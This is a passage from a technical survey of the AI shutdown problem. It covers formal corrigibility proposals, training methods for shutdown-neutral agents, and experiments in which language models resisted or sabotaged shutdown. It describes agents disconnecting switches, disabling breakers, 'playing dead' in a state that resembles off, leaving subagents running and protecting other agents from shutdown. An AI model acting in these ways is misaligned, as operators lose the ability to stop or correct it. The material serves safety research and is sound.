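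The theorem shows that the agent defers if the designer can measure deference and rewards it enough. The rules of the game again require the agent to obey a veto. A corrigible agent can still be harmful. In Nayebi's example, the act is worth −2, switching off is worth −1, and the human approves everything, so the agent asks for approval and then does the more harmful thing. Nayebi therefore needs Carey and Everitt's vigilance and caution conditions to guarantee a benefit.

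Every switch meets Nayebi's formal definition of a working switch. The definition counts as off any state that the system enters when the agent waits and the human answers OFF, and it requires only that this answer lead to an off state. A press in the warehouse robot's Disabled state leads back to Disabled, so Disabled would count as off. A modeller can fix this by labelling the off states independently of what the switch does.

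Nayebi extends the result to several rounds and to agents that create other agents, provided that these inherit the same five rewards. The margin in favour of waiting must now exceed the total possible change in later rounds. With the impact penalty used here, adjusting the weights can achieve this only if the discount factor is below 1/3. The warehouse robot's discount factor is 0.9, so the bound on later changes is 18 times the largest possible reward for one round, while the margin is always less than twice that reward. Nayebi suggests clipping the rewards of agents with higher discount factors but gives no bound for that case. The guarantee of a benefit over several rounds requires every safe round to be worth at least B, the most a round can be worth, and even then it allows no error in the learned rewards.

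Nayebi shows that if an attacker can modify the agent, no program can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. To prove this, Nayebi constructs an agent that runs an arbitrary program and misbehaves exactly when that program halts, so a general test would solve the halting problem. This obstacle does not arise for finite models, such as those on which a model checker tests AG EF off, or when only a limited number of steps is checked. For the limited check, Nayebi proposes sampling runs and accepting the agent if the estimated rate of violations is below a quarter. An agent that misbehaves in one run out of ten could therefore pass, even though the test is meant to certify that it never misbehaves.

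### Building a goal around the choice to heed a stop

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) returns to a single reward and gives the agent an explicit option to refuse. It treats shutdown as a special case of changing an agent's goal, and includes the current goal in the state. People send goal updates through channels that the designer has declared proper. Every ordinary action has two versions, one that accepts any update that arrives through these channels during that step and one that rejects it without penalty.

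Suppose the warehouse robot can heed or ignore presses in this way and receives a reward of 0 in Off. Under its original goal, it prefers to work and ignore any press, which is worth 10. Heeding a press on the present step and ignoring all later ones is worth 1 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 9.1. Disconnecting the switch is worth 9. Because the robot can ignore presses without losing reward, it no longer has a reason to give up reward to disconnect the switch.

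Hudson then constructs a new goal in which the reward for an action is the long-term value, under the original goal, of the version that rejects updates. The agent also gets a small bonus δ if it chooses the version that accepts them.

| Action in Working | Value under the original goal | Reward under the new goal |
|---|---|---|
| work, ignore a press | 10 | 10 |
| work, heed a press | 9.1 | 10 + δ |
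| disable, ignore a press | 9 | 9 |
| disable, heed a press | 9 | 9 + δ |

The robot now works and obeys the shutdown switch. Its new discount factor is 0, so it considers only the immediate reward, which already includes a long-term forecast. With a positive discount factor, it would again have a reason to avoid shutdown so it could keep collecting rewards.

Hudson defines a goal as corrigible if the agent's best actions would be the same in a world where proper updates never took effect. The proof relies on neither the value of rejecting an update nor the bonus depending on what the update would have done, so blocking updates leaves the ranking of actions unchanged. The coin problem also disappears, because a press that the agent assumes it will reject cannot spare it any bad news. If the agent must learn the long-term values, errors in them do not affect its choice between heeding and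 ignoring, because it uses the same estimate for both.

The theorem assumes that the robot can reject an update without penalty, so engineers have to build a switch that the robot could ignore. The original goal must not include its own preservation as an end in itself. To show that the agent performs as well as before, Hudson also assumes that the world responds to the agent in the same way whatever its goal, except in how often updates take effect. An extension covers agents that the robot builds, if the designer can identify the actions that would create disobedient ones.

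The new goal leaves some of the earlier problems unsolved. If disconnecting the switch did not reduce the robot's utility, it would be worth the same as working, so Hudson advises designers to make interference reduce utility. As under safe interruptibility, a robot that works faster without its switch may disconnect it and still meet the definition. The robot would also leave the loose relay alone, since tightening it is worth 9.99 + δ and leaving it is worth 10 + δ. Hudson's definition does not require such repairs, although Soares and colleagues' informal definition does.

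Hudson tested the method in two small gridworlds. The first extends the off-switch environment from *AI Safety Gridworlds*. One tile sends a proper shutdown signal and another an improper one, each with 90% probability. A button can disable each tile. Over 64 training runs, agents with the transformed goal accepted a proper shutdown in 89% of runs when both tiles were active and in 92% when only the proper one was. Agents with the ordinary goal accepted it in 6% and 8% of runs, respectively. When Hudson removed the option to reject, agents accepted shutdown in fewer than 2% of runs, and most pressed a disabling button instead.

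In the second gridworld, an agent collects ripe and unripe fruit, and picking a supervised unripe fruit triggers an update that makes it collect only ripe fruit. Agents with the transformed goal accepted between 95% and 98% of these updates, depending on how much fruit there was. Agents given a large fixed reward for accepting updates accepted nearly as many when fruit was plentiful (96%), but only 74% when it was scarce. Hudson acknowledges that the method still needs testing on language models.

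In the first gridworld, Hudson counted disabling the improper tile as correct behaviour. The agent cannot reject an improper stop without losing reward, so its long-term values still include the loss from such a stop, which gives it a reason to prevent one. If the designer of the warehouse robot declares the operator's switch a proper channel but forgets the circuit breaker, the robot will obey the switch but may still give up some reward to disable the breaker.

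## Shutdown as the end of a history

A formal description can model shutdown as the end of the agent's trajectory rather than as a state or an action. The trajectory is the sequence of states the agent passes through and actions it takes, so an agent that someone turns off early has a shorter trajectory than one that keeps running.

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) writes a trajectory as a list of numbers for what the agent achieves at each step, followed by the word *shutdown*. For the warehouse robot, each number can be the boxes moved in that step. In one history, the robot moves one box in each of two steps before the operator presses the switch, which gives ⟨1, 1, shutdown⟩. In another, it spends a step disconnecting the switch, then moves one box in each of three steps before the operator cuts the power to the whole building, which gives ⟨0, 1, 1, 1, shutdown⟩. The lengths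 are 2 and 4, not counting the *shutdown* entry.

If Off is instead an absorbing state that gives zero reward, the same histories are 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, … and 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, …, and both are infinite. A rule that the robot must not prefer one history to another of a different length then forbids nothing, because all histories have the same length. The robot can disconnect its switch to gain one extra box without breaking the rule. For the rule to have any effect, the designer has to redefine length as the number of steps before the robot enters Off.

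If the operator can restart the robot, the designer must also decide whether to measure a history's length to the first stop or the last. If the designer uses the first stop, a history that ends there and one that continues after a restart have the same length, so the robot may prefer the restart and give something up to bring it about. If the designer uses the last stop, a history with a pause in the middle can be as long as one without, and the robot may give something up to prevent the pause because it moves more boxes without it. In Thornley's notation, nothing follows *shutdown*, so shutdown is automatically permanent, as a terminal state is.

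### When an agent will interfere with the button

Thornley's theorems concern the choice between leaving a shutdown button alone, preventing a press and causing one. They do not assume that the agent maximises a reward. They assume only that it has preferences over lotteries, which are probability distributions over trajectories, and that these preferences meet certain conditions. The First Theorem has six:

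- **Option Set Independence:** the agent's preference between two lotteries does not depend on what else is available.
- **Backward Induction:** the agent predicts what it would choose at the next step in each situation, and judges its present actions by those predictions.
- **Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation:** the agent does not care, in itself, whether it tried to interfere with the button.
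- **Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries:** moving probability between outcomes that the agent finds equally good makes no difference to it.
- **Transitivity:** if the agent ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, it ranks X at least as high as Z.
- **Better Chances:** the agent prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of X, with Y otherwise, to a lower one.

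According to the theorem, such an agent will reliably prevent a press if it prefers the button unpressed, and reliably cause one if it prefers the button pressed. In Thornley's setting, the three actions change only the probability of a press. The agent also doesn't mind having interfered, so the value of each outcome doesn't depend on which action came before it. Under Better Chances, the agent therefore chooses the action that makes its preferred outcome most likely.

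This leaves agents that have no preference about the button. The Second Theorem shows how rare they are if preferences are also complete. An agent can lack a preference between two options in two ways. If it is indifferent, any small improvement to one option makes it prefer that option. If it has what Thornley calls a preferential gap, it may still lack a preference after a small improvement. Completeness rules out gaps, so an agent that lacks a preference between X and Y must be indifferent between them, and by Transitivity anything it prefers to X it also prefers to Y.

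Suppose a robot's short and long trajectories can each yield 0 to 5 boxes, and the robot prefers more boxes to fewer among trajectories of the same length. This gives 36 pairs of one short and one long trajectory. Each short trajectory can be exactly as good as at most one long trajectory, so the robot can lack a preference in at most 6 pairs. In the other 30 or more, it has a reason to prevent or cause a button press. Matching the reward in Off to the reward for work makes the robot indifferent in just one pair, so that fix fails as soon as the value of work changes.

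### Patience and its price

Interfering with a shutdown button usually takes time or energy, which might be enough to deter the agent. Thornley's Third Theorem drops the assumption that interference takes no time or energy. It keeps Option Set Independence, Transitivity and Completeness, and assumes that the agent cares only about its utility at each step and when shutdown occurs. It also assumes that the agent is somewhat patient: it will sometimes give up utility now to gain more later, and will sometimes turn down utility now because it would lose too much later.

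The proof compares a history that continues with the same history cut short by a press. If a patient agent prefers the continuing history, it prefers even more a version in which it gives up something early and gains more after the point where the press would have come. By Transitivity, it also prefers this version to the history cut short, so it is willing to give something up to avoid the press. If the agent instead prefers the history cut short, the same reasoning in reverse shows that it will give something up to cause the press. If it is indifferent between the two histories, both conclusions follow.

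Thornley illustrates this with an agent that discovers facts. It would rather discover 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first, and it regards a last step with no discoveries as no better than stopping one step earlier. It therefore prefers ⟨0, 101, shutdown⟩ to ⟨50, shutdown⟩, so it will forgo 50 facts to keep running for one more step. A more patient agent will forgo more. If its discount factor is γ, it will forgo any number of facts below 101γ, which means up to 50 if γ is 0.5, 90 if γ is 0.9 and 99 if γ is 0.99.

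Making an agent less patient reduces how much it will give up to interfere, but also makes it less useful. Thornley thinks this approach has some promise, provided people can ensure that interfering requires the agent to give up more than it is willing to.

Another option is to train the agent to dislike interfering with the button, which would violate one of the First Theorem's conditions. Thornley has the same doubt about this as Soares and colleagues had about penalties for deception. The agent may find a method that its training missed, such as building a decoy button or creating a copy of itself that doesn't respond to the button. The aversion might also be too weak to withstand an unusually good opportunity. Utility indifference violates Option Set Independence and has the drawbacks already described. Thornley chose to violate Completeness instead.

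### Preferences only between trajectories of the same length

The resulting idea is the POST-Agents Proposal, which Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) set out to test in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*. POST (Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories) requires an agent to have preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length, and none between trajectories of different lengths. Preference is defined here by behaviour, so an agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X when offered the two, and lacks a preference if it chooses at random.

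A robot that satisfies POST always chooses ten boxes over nine if the robot stops at the same time either way. But it chooses at random between one box in a short history and ten in a long one, and would still do so if the long history contained a thousand. No single scale of value can represent this, because the robot needs a separate ranking for each length. (Other researchers reach incomplete preferences without using length. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) represents shutdown as a variable attached to each act, equal to 1 if the agent shuts down and 0 if not.)

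Choosing at random whether to disconnect the switch would not be enough. The proposal relies on the fact that, in practice, an action rarely determines when an agent will stop and only makes some trajectory lengths more likely than others. An agent with no preference between two outcomes should not give anything up to change their odds. An agent that follows this principle and satisfies POST is neutral, meaning it never gives anything up to shift probability from one trajectory length to another.

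Suppose the robot's shift lasts ten steps, and there is a 50% chance that the operator will turn it off after the first. Disconnecting the switch uses up the first step, but reduces the chance of an early stop to 1%, since the cable may still make contact.

| Action | Boxes if off after step 1 | Boxes if off after step 10 | Expected boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| leave the switch connected | 1 (chance 50%) | 10 (chance 50%) | 5.5 |
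| disconnect it | 0 (chance 1%) | 9 (chance 99%) | 8.91 |

A robot that maximises the expected number of boxes disconnects the switch. A neutral robot compares the actions separately for each length of history. Whether it stops early or late, it has one more box if it leaves the switch connected. The only advantage of disconnecting it is a better chance of the longer history, and a neutral robot gives that no weight, so it leaves the switch connected.

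The 1% matters because, in the original warehouse model, *disable* removes any possibility of being turned off, so its outcome has no length in common with the outcome of leaving the switch connected. POST then gives the robot no reason to choose one action over the other, and it may disconnect the switch at random. A modeller can easily write that certainty into a table, but a robot that learned about its surroundings from experience would probably never be so certain.

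Neutrality also doesn't settle which action to choose when each is better at one of the lengths. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, therefore use a stronger condition, Neutrality+. For each action, the agent adds up the expected utilities at each possible length, without weighting them by the probability of that length, and chooses the action with the higher total. In the table, the totals are 11 and 9. The agent acts like an expected utility maximiser that is certain it can't influence when it will be shut down.

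A Neutrality+ robot refuses a bet that an agent with utility indifference accepts, in which it wins one box if nobody presses the switch and loses a thousand if somebody does. It refuses because the short history counts as much in its total as the long one. But it has no reason to tighten a loose relay, since the repair reduces what it achieves at every length and otherwise only makes an early stop more likely. It may also disconnect a switch that slows it down. If it moved 1.3 boxes per step without the switch, its total would be 11.7 for disconnecting it and 11 for leaving it connected.

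### A reward that discounts repeated lengths

To train agents to satisfy POST, Thornley and colleagues use small gridworlds in which an agent collects coins. In their main example, a run ends after 4 steps unless the agent crosses a "shutdown-delay button", which adds 4 more. The best coin within reach is worth 2 in a short run and 3 in a long one. The ideal agent crosses the button half the time and always takes the best coin it can reach in the time it has.

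An ordinary reward would teach the agent to press the button every time. The researchers instead group runs of the same gridworld into a series and pay less for lengths that the agent has already chosen often. Their reward is called DReST, for Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories. In the i-th run of a series, a coin of value c earns

λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

where λ is a constant between 0 and 1, N is the number of earlier runs in the series with the same length, k is the number of lengths available, and m is the most the agent could collect in a run of that length. Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent has chosen the long one in both of its first two runs. In the third run, the rewards for a long run are multiplied by 0.9 and those for a short run by about 1.11.

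The agent could collect the higher rewards by alternating, but it has no memory of earlier runs and nothing in the gridworld shows which run it is in, so the best it can do is choose at random. Thornley and colleagues prove that any policy that maximises the reward over a series of at least two runs also maximises two measures, *usefulness* and *neutrality*. Usefulness is the average share of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length it has chosen. Neutrality is the entropy of its choice of length. With two lengths, this is 1 for an even split, 0.47 for a 90/10 split and 0 for an agent that always makes the same choice.

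In the first experiments, agents with a simple table of action probabilities learned to be useful and neutral in nine gridworlds. They did not need many more runs than agents with an ordinary reward to learn to collect coins. But each agent was trained in a single gridworld, so the results did not show whether anything it learned would carry over to another.

Cullen and colleagues tested this with neural networks, using A2C and PPO, another standard algorithm. They trained agents on 976 gridworlds for 100 million steps, used 96 more to choose the settings, and tested the agents on another 200 whose designs did not appear in training, even in rotated or reflected form. It was not obvious that either algorithm would work, because both estimate how much reward to expect, and under DReST the reward depends on earlier runs that the agent cannot see.

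They also fine-tuned a language model on 400 written descriptions of similar choices. Each description listed five plans, such as pressing the button and collecting the coin worth 4. The correct behaviour was to choose the best short plan half the time and the best long plan the other half.

| Trained with DReST | Usefulness in tests | Neutrality in tests |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| A2C | 0.75 | 0.77 |
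| Language model | 1.0 | 0.96 |

An agent that split its choices 79/21 in every gridworld would have a neutrality of about 0.75, so the gridworld agents still chose one length noticeably more often. Their usefulness was 11% (PPO) and 18% (A2C) higher than for agents trained with an ordinary reward. Cullen and colleagues suspect this is because the randomness kept them from memorising the training gridworlds.

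These tests measure POST, but the safety argument depends on neutrality in the everyday sense of not paying to change when shutdown comes. A later post, also called *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, reports a test in which language models could pay to influence when they were shut down, a situation absent from their training. DReST reduced the average probability of paying from 0.62 to 0.30 for a Qwen model and from 0.42 to 0.23 for a Llama model. A neutral agent would never pay, so the move from POST to neutrality was only partial. The share of prompts on which paying was the most likely choice fell from 59% to 1% for Qwen and from 53% to zero for Llama. After training, a model that always gave its most likely answer would therefore almost never pay, but one that sampled its answers at random still often would.

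### Exploitation and training

Agents with incomplete preferences may be open to exploitation. Suppose the robot is about to have a long history with ten boxes, and someone offers it a short history with five instead. It lacks a preference between the two, so it may accept. If it is then offered a long history with nine boxes, it may accept that too. It would then have one box fewer than it started with, although it would never have traded ten boxes for nine directly. An agent that noticed this might protect itself by completing its preferences, and Thornley's theorems would then apply to it again.

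The usual reply is that the agent can avoid such losses by making a plan and keeping to it. For instance, it can refuse any offer that is worse than something it has already given up. Some philosophers consider it irrational for a choice to depend on past options, but an engineer only needs the agent to behave this way reliably. The agent must, however, remember the options it has given up, so in an MDP they would have to be part of the state.

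Another worry is that training may not produce random choice. Every ordinary MDP has an optimal deterministic policy, so an agent can do as well as possible without choosing at random. DReST avoids this problem by hiding earlier runs from the agent. This works in a gridworld, but it is less clear how to hide earlier runs from agents that keep records of their work.

### Whether the problem is as hard as the theorems suggest

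In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad accepts Thornley's proofs but denies that they support fears of an existential catastrophe. They would support those fears only if it were difficult to build a competent agent that shuts down on request when its actions would otherwise lead to such a catastrophe. Thorstad argues that the theorems leave out the request. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. An artificial agent may likewise prefer to keep running until someone asks it to stop.

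A shutdown request could change the agent's choice in two ways. First, as in the off-switch game, the request is evidence that continuing may be dangerous. Suppose that continuing is worth 10 to the robot and being off is worth 0. If a request convinces the robot that there is a 2% chance of an accident worth −1,000, continuing is worth 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 1,000 = −10.2, and the robot prefers to be off. The First Theorem still applies, but it now implies that the robot will press its own switch. Second, the agent may care about respecting people's wishes. It is then not indifferent between obeying and evading a request, so one of the theorem's conditions fails.

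Both replies assume that the agent gives some weight to human interests. A robot that cares only about boxes learns from the request that someone is about to press the switch, so it has more reason to disconnect it. Thornley and colleagues object that solutions of this kind seem to require solving the alignment problem first. Thorstad responds that an agent can fall well short of doing everything people want and still avoid causing a catastrophe after an emphatic warning. This seems right, but a robot that would stop to prevent a disaster may still disconnect its switch when the operator only wants to clean the floor.

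Thorstad makes a similar criticism of Krakovna and Kramar's result, which he takes to assume that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that fits its training. He argues that an agent that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino snake merely because it has never seen one. Experience with shutdown requests may carry over to new situations in the same way.

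He also finds the experimental evidence weak. In a study by Schlatter and colleagues, three of thirteen language models kept solving maths problems in 88% to 95% of runs after a warning that the next problem would trigger their shutdown. Telling them to allow shutdown reduced the rate to 2% or less for two of them, but only to 72% for the third, Grok 4. Other researchers found that the three models they tested stopped resisting when the instructions explained how to comply.

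A larger test supports part of this diagnosis. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted shutdown requests into recorded coding sessions and gave seven recent models a way to check that a request was genuine. Across 63,000 trials, the models failed to comply in 0.8% to 3.6% of cases, depending on the set of tasks. When the researchers removed the check, one model's failure rate on a set of command-line tasks rose from 0% to 23%, and another's from 11.7% to 47.5%. Uncertainty about who is asking therefore seems to explain much of the resistance, but not all. In sessions from real developers' work, 61% of the failures came after the model had received confirmation that the request was genuine. These results do not show what a model would do if a catastrophe were at stake.

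Thorstad's remaining objection is that POST makes agents less useful. In one of Cullen and colleagues' gridworlds, an agent can collect a coin worth 2 in a short run or one worth 4 in a long run. An agent that always chooses the long run gets 4, while one that chooses at random averages 3. Both score 1 on Cullen and colleagues' measure of usefulness, because it takes the chosen length as given. If the second coin were worth 100, the averages would be 100 and 51. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense, but argue that rewarding the total number of coins would teach the agent to prefer longer runs. They expect the loss of usefulness to be smaller in deployment, where a Neutrality+ agent no longer chooses the length of its run at random.

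Such an agent still won't give up anything to keep itself running, even when its operator would want it to. Suppose the robot in the table above has a 50% chance of being stopped after the first step by a flat battery instead of by its operator. Recharging takes up that step and reduces the chance to 1%. If a flat battery ends the history, the numbers are the same as before, so the robot doesn't recharge. The designer can avoid this by letting the history continue until the end of the shift, with the robot standing idle if its battery is flat. Every history then has ten steps, and the robot recharges because it expects 8.91 boxes if it does and 5.5 if it doesn't. The designer therefore has to decide which ways of stopping count as shutdown, because the robot won't give up any boxes to avoid those.

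## States that look like off but are not

A proof that the warehouse robot always reaches Off is about a label in a model, and the modeller has to decide which real situations that label covers. Every encoding described so far assumes that the modeller has decided correctly. The decision can be wrong because a state only resembles off, since a robot that stands still with its lights out may still be able to start again. It can also be wrong because only part of the system has stopped.

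### Safe states in a changed environment

Gunter and colleagues ask when an agent that shuts down in testing will also shut down in a different deployment environment. The modeller chooses which states count as safe, and the agent can't leave them. In these states, the agent might have turned itself off, handed control to people for the rest of the run, or taken some other irreversible step. The modeller can also add conditions, such as counting only shutdowns within five minutes of deployment.

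A bisimulation metric measures how much two environments differ by assigning a distance to any two states. For each action, it takes a weighted sum of the difference in immediate reward and the difference between the probability distributions over next states. The distance is the largest of these sums. The difference between distributions is the "earth mover's" distance. If each distribution is a pile of sand, this is the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other, where work is the amount of sand times how far it moves. The same metric determines how far apart two next states are, so the definition refers to itself, but a solution always exists.

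One example is a warehouse robot that has no *disable* action and gets no reward in Off. With weights of 0.1 for rewards and 0.9 for destinations, the distance D between Off and Working depends on the action *work*. In Working, this action gives a reward of 1 and leads back to Working with probability 0.9. In Off, it gives a reward of 0. So D = 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.9D, which gives D = 0.53. If the operator in a second warehouse presses the switch with probability 0.095 instead of 0.1, the two Working states are only 0.013 apart. The distance between two whole environments is the largest gap between any state and its nearest counterpart in the other environment, which here is also 0.013.

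The theorem applies when, in the original environment, every policy whose value is within ε of the best possible reaches a safe state within N steps on average, wherever it starts. In any sufficiently similar environment, every policy within ε/2 of the best then reaches a safe state within N + 1 steps on average, provided that no unsafe state lies too close to a safe one. In the example, a robot that works until someone turns it off runs for 10 steps on average in the original warehouse and 10.5 in the other.

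How close a new environment must be to count as "sufficiently similar" depends on the original environment, and Gunter and colleagues warn that the permitted change may be too small to be useful in practice. Computing the distances is also slow. For environments with chance transitions, doubling the number of states in both environments multiplies the worst-case time by more than 32.

The definition of safety is also weak. Suppose a robot in Disabled has a 0.1% chance at each step of losing power permanently. It reaches Off after 1,000 steps on average, so it meets the definition with N = 1,000, although the operator still has no working switch. A very small change of this kind can make any environment "safe".

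### Playing dead

The proviso about unsafe states rules out what Gunter and colleagues call "playing dead", in which an agent enters a state that closely resembles a safe one but has a way out. They compare it to the behaviour of digital organisms in experiments on computational evolution.

To add this to the warehouse example, we create a state called Dozing and make every press lead there instead of to Off. In Dozing, the robot stands still and receives no reward. If it chooses *work*, it usually stays in Dozing, but with a small probability it returns to Working. Unlike an authorised restart, this return doesn't require anyone outside to do anything.

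If the robot tries to wake at every step and succeeds with probability q each time, it is running again after 1/q steps on average. The table compares this with what an observer would see and with the distance from Dozing to Off.

| Chance of waking per step | Average time until it runs again | Chance of no movement in 50 steps | Distance from Off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 steps | 61% | 0.045 |
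| 0.1% | 1,000 steps | 95% | 0.0047 |
| 0.01% | 10,000 steps | 99.5% | 0.00047 |

If the robot has a 0.1% chance of waking at each step, a technician who watches it for 50 steps after a press will probably conclude that it is off. It wakes after about 1,000 steps, works for 10 steps on average until the next press, and then dozes again. The changed warehouse is at a distance of only 0.0047 from the original, but the robot never reaches Off.

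The distance is small because the metric gives less weight to later differences, much as discounting does. With weights of 0.01 and 0.99, the distance from Off to Dozing is about 9% of the distance from Off to Working, compared with 0.9% under the original weights. But for any fixed weights, the distance from Off to Dozing can be made as small as we like by lowering the chance of waking.

A model checker treats the two states differently. CTL counts a transition however small its probability, so if the modeller labels Dozing as off, AG (off → AG off) fails and the tool prints the path back to Working. The check that off is reachable still passes. If only the real Off state has that label, the reachability check fails, because no path leads there any more. The model checker can find the fault only if the model includes the transition from Dozing to Working, and a modeller who believes that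 the robot is off will have left it out.

Gunter and colleagues exclude playing dead by requiring the safe states to be isolated. If the theorem allows changes smaller than δ, every unsafe state must be more than √δ away from every safe one. To cover the change from Off to Dozing at 0.1%, the theorem would need a δ above 0.0047. Every unsafe state would then have to be more than about 0.07 away from every safe one, and Dozing is closer than that. A developer relying on the theorem must therefore already know that the new environment contains no state like Dozing.

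In their construction, as in this version of the warehouse, no policy can reach the real off state, because every route to it has been removed. The robot's preferences would matter if it could choose between Off and Dozing after a press. With a discount factor of 0.9, Dozing is worth about 0.047 to the robot, because of the small chance of working again, while Off is worth 0. A robot that maximises reward therefore dozes. A reward of 0.005 per step in Off would reverse its choice, if the designer could tell the two states apart when assigning the reward.

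### A bound for language models

The theorem about near-optimal policies requires a known reward function. For language models, Gunter and colleagues prove a different result, about the probability that one fixed policy ever reaches a safe state. The policy is the language model itself, and each action is a token, which is a word or piece of a word. A state consists of an embedding, the list of numbers a layer of the network uses to represent its input, and facts about the world that the language model cannot see.

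A change to the environment can shift the embeddings, as when a user words a request differently, or alter what follows from an action. The size of the change is

½ × (number of states) × b × (total shift of the embeddings) + (total change in transition probabilities)

where b limits how fast the model's output probabilities can change as an embedding moves. For small enough changes, the probability of shutdown falls by less than B times this size, where B = k(1 + k)n. Here n is the number of safe states and k = 1/(1 − λ). The number λ, an eigenvalue of the transition matrix, measures how slowly the agent leaves the states from which it can still shut down.

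The robot without *disable* has only one such state, Working, and stays there with probability 0.9 if it always works. So λ = 0.9, k = 10 and B = 110, and a change of size 0.0001 can lower the probability of shutdown by at most about 1.1 percentage points. If the operator pressed the switch on only one step in a thousand, B would be about a million. The limit for the same change would then be above 1, which is uninformative because a probability cannot fall by more than 1. The bound is therefore most informative for agents that stop quickly.

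The result assumes a finite number of states, a policy that varies smoothly with the embedding, and the same distribution of starting states before and after the change. It compares transitions state by state, so a press that leads to Dozing instead of Off counts as a large change, no matter how similar the two states look. This avoids the weakness of the bisimulation metric, but the bound gives no assurance for a change that large.

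Gunter and colleagues expect the bound to become less useful as models improve. A more capable model is better at telling a test from real use, so its embeddings of the two will be further apart. Developers can at least measure that gap, since they can read the embeddings directly.

### Where the agent ends

Even a robot that has lost power for good may have left something running elsewhere. Before the operator shut it down, it may have given a task to a second robot, scheduled a program on the warehouse computer, or copied its own software to another machine.

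An agent can turn itself off but leave a helper running. The definition of corrigibility by Soares and colleagues addresses this by letting a corrigible agent create new agents only if those are corrigible too. Carey and Everitt instead include subagents in the shutdown event. Their variable S records a shutdown only if the system and any subagents have shut down, so an agent that leaves a helper running fails their obedience condition.

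The two requirements can differ when the robot starts a helper that ignores all instructions but always finishes before a requested shutdown would take effect. The robot can still be obedient under Carey and Everitt's definition, but Soares and colleagues' rule would forbid it to create the helper. The latter rule is safer if the helper might run for longer than the robot expects.

Neither definition settles what counts as a subagent. Suppose the robot has told a conveyor to deliver a box every hour. The conveyor makes no decisions, but it keeps filling the aisle after the robot stops. Gunter and colleagues let the modeller count a shutdown as safe only if the agent has created no remote subagents, though they acknowledge that this may be hard to quantify. A modeller can avoid having to define "subagent" by listing the processes and standing orders that must have ended before the agent counts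 as "off".

Valmari's terminal states already require every process in the model to have stopped. Showing that each process can stop is not enough. For example, two robots might look after each other, each turning the other back on in the next step if it finds it off, as some software does to keep a service available. An operator who can press only one switch per step can turn off either robot, but will never have both off at the same time.

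Suppose the operator turns off robot 1. In the next step robot 2 turns it back on. Even if the operator turns off robot 2 in that same step, robot 1 is now running and will restart it. From every state the operator can turn off either robot, so AG EF off₁ and AG EF off₂ both hold. But AG EF (off₁ ∧ off₂) fails, because the system never reaches a state in which both are off. One switch that cuts the power to both robots at once would fix this.

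This example also shows that permanence depends on where the modeller draws the agent's boundary, because permanence allows restarts by someone outside that boundary. If the boundary encloses only robot 1, robot 2 can keep restarting it, and robot 1 passes the test even though it is never off for more than a step. To avoid this, the modeller has to name the people who may restart the system and treat every other restart as a failure.

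Incentives can cause a similar failure even when no robot has a built-in restart rule. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (2026) extends the off-switch game to several agents and finds that individually corrigible agents can become incorrigible as a group when they account for how the others will act.

The number of processes matters even if none resists. If a stop signal has an independent 95% chance of reaching each process, it stops all of them 77% of the time when there are five and 36% of the time when there are twenty. A finite model also has to limit how many copies can exist, so a proof that every copy stops does not cover an agent that exceeds the limit.

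In practice, someone also needs the authority to send the shutdown signal. Financial Express reports that *The Law of Stop*, a 2026 paper by Oren Perez, examined 1,213 AI incidents and found no usable stop in roughly 80% of them. In four out of five of those cases, according to the paper, the missing element was legal rather than technical. In September 2026, California's governor ordered recommendations on an emergency shutdown mechanism for the most capable AI models, with continuing independent checks that it works. The people running those checks will need a list of what the mechanism has to stop.

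### Tests on language-model agents

In a maths-problem experiment by Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, some models kept working after a shutdown warning. The experiment's environment fails the non-refusal test by design, because the model can take actions that prevent the shutdown, and the researchers measured how often it did so. The three models that resisted in most runs were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4. As Thorstad recounts, Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs when the instructions made clear that it should allow shutdown even at the expense of its task. The rate fell to 2% when the instructions gave allowing shutdown priority over every other instruction.

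Rajamanoharan and Nanda's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), a follow-up from Google DeepMind, attributes the behaviour to conflicting instructions. The three models they tested also stopped resisting when told that the shutdown would wipe them and replace them with a more capable system. This strongly supports the explanation, because a model trying to preserve itself should have resisted more. Gemini's written reasoning also suggested that it had identified the setting as simulated, and it sometimes treated the shutdown notice as part of the puzzle.

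Rajamanoharan and Nanda still consider the original result a legitimate concern, because small differences in wording can change what a model does, and a developer cannot anticipate every situation. Thorstad adds that the experiment was a single task with no significant harm at stake, and that most of the thirteen models did not show the problem.

*Shutdown Sabotage Propensities in Multi-Agent Systems*, a September 2026 paper by Knecht, Schaller, Summerfield and Hagendorff, tests whether agents will interfere with another agent's shutdown. The agents had no task to complete, only an instruction to explore their surroundings, so an unfinished task cannot explain the results. Across 17 models, agents interfered in 38.3% of multi-agent runs and 8.4% of control runs.

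Interference became more common when the shutdown seemed harder to reverse and when more agents were present. Forbidding interference reduced it but did not eliminate it. According to etailment's *KI-Agenten sabotieren Abschaltung in 38,3 Prozent der Versuche* (2026), the rate also fell when the agent due for shutdown was a stranger to the others, and considerably when the environment presented shutdown as routine. An unrelated task almost eliminated interference, but the rate rose again when the task itself triggered the shutdown.

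The 38.3% is therefore a poor estimate of what a group of busy agents would do. It is more relevant to a system in which some agents are assigned to monitor others or turn them off. Financial Express stresses that the experiments took place in controlled environments and do not show that AI systems would resist a real shutdown or defeat a well-designed mechanism.

This study also bears on non-refusal by a group of agents. An agent that does nothing while another protects it passes the non-refusal test if the boundary encloses only the protected agent, even though the operator has failed to stop it. The test must therefore require that no agent in the system can block the signal.

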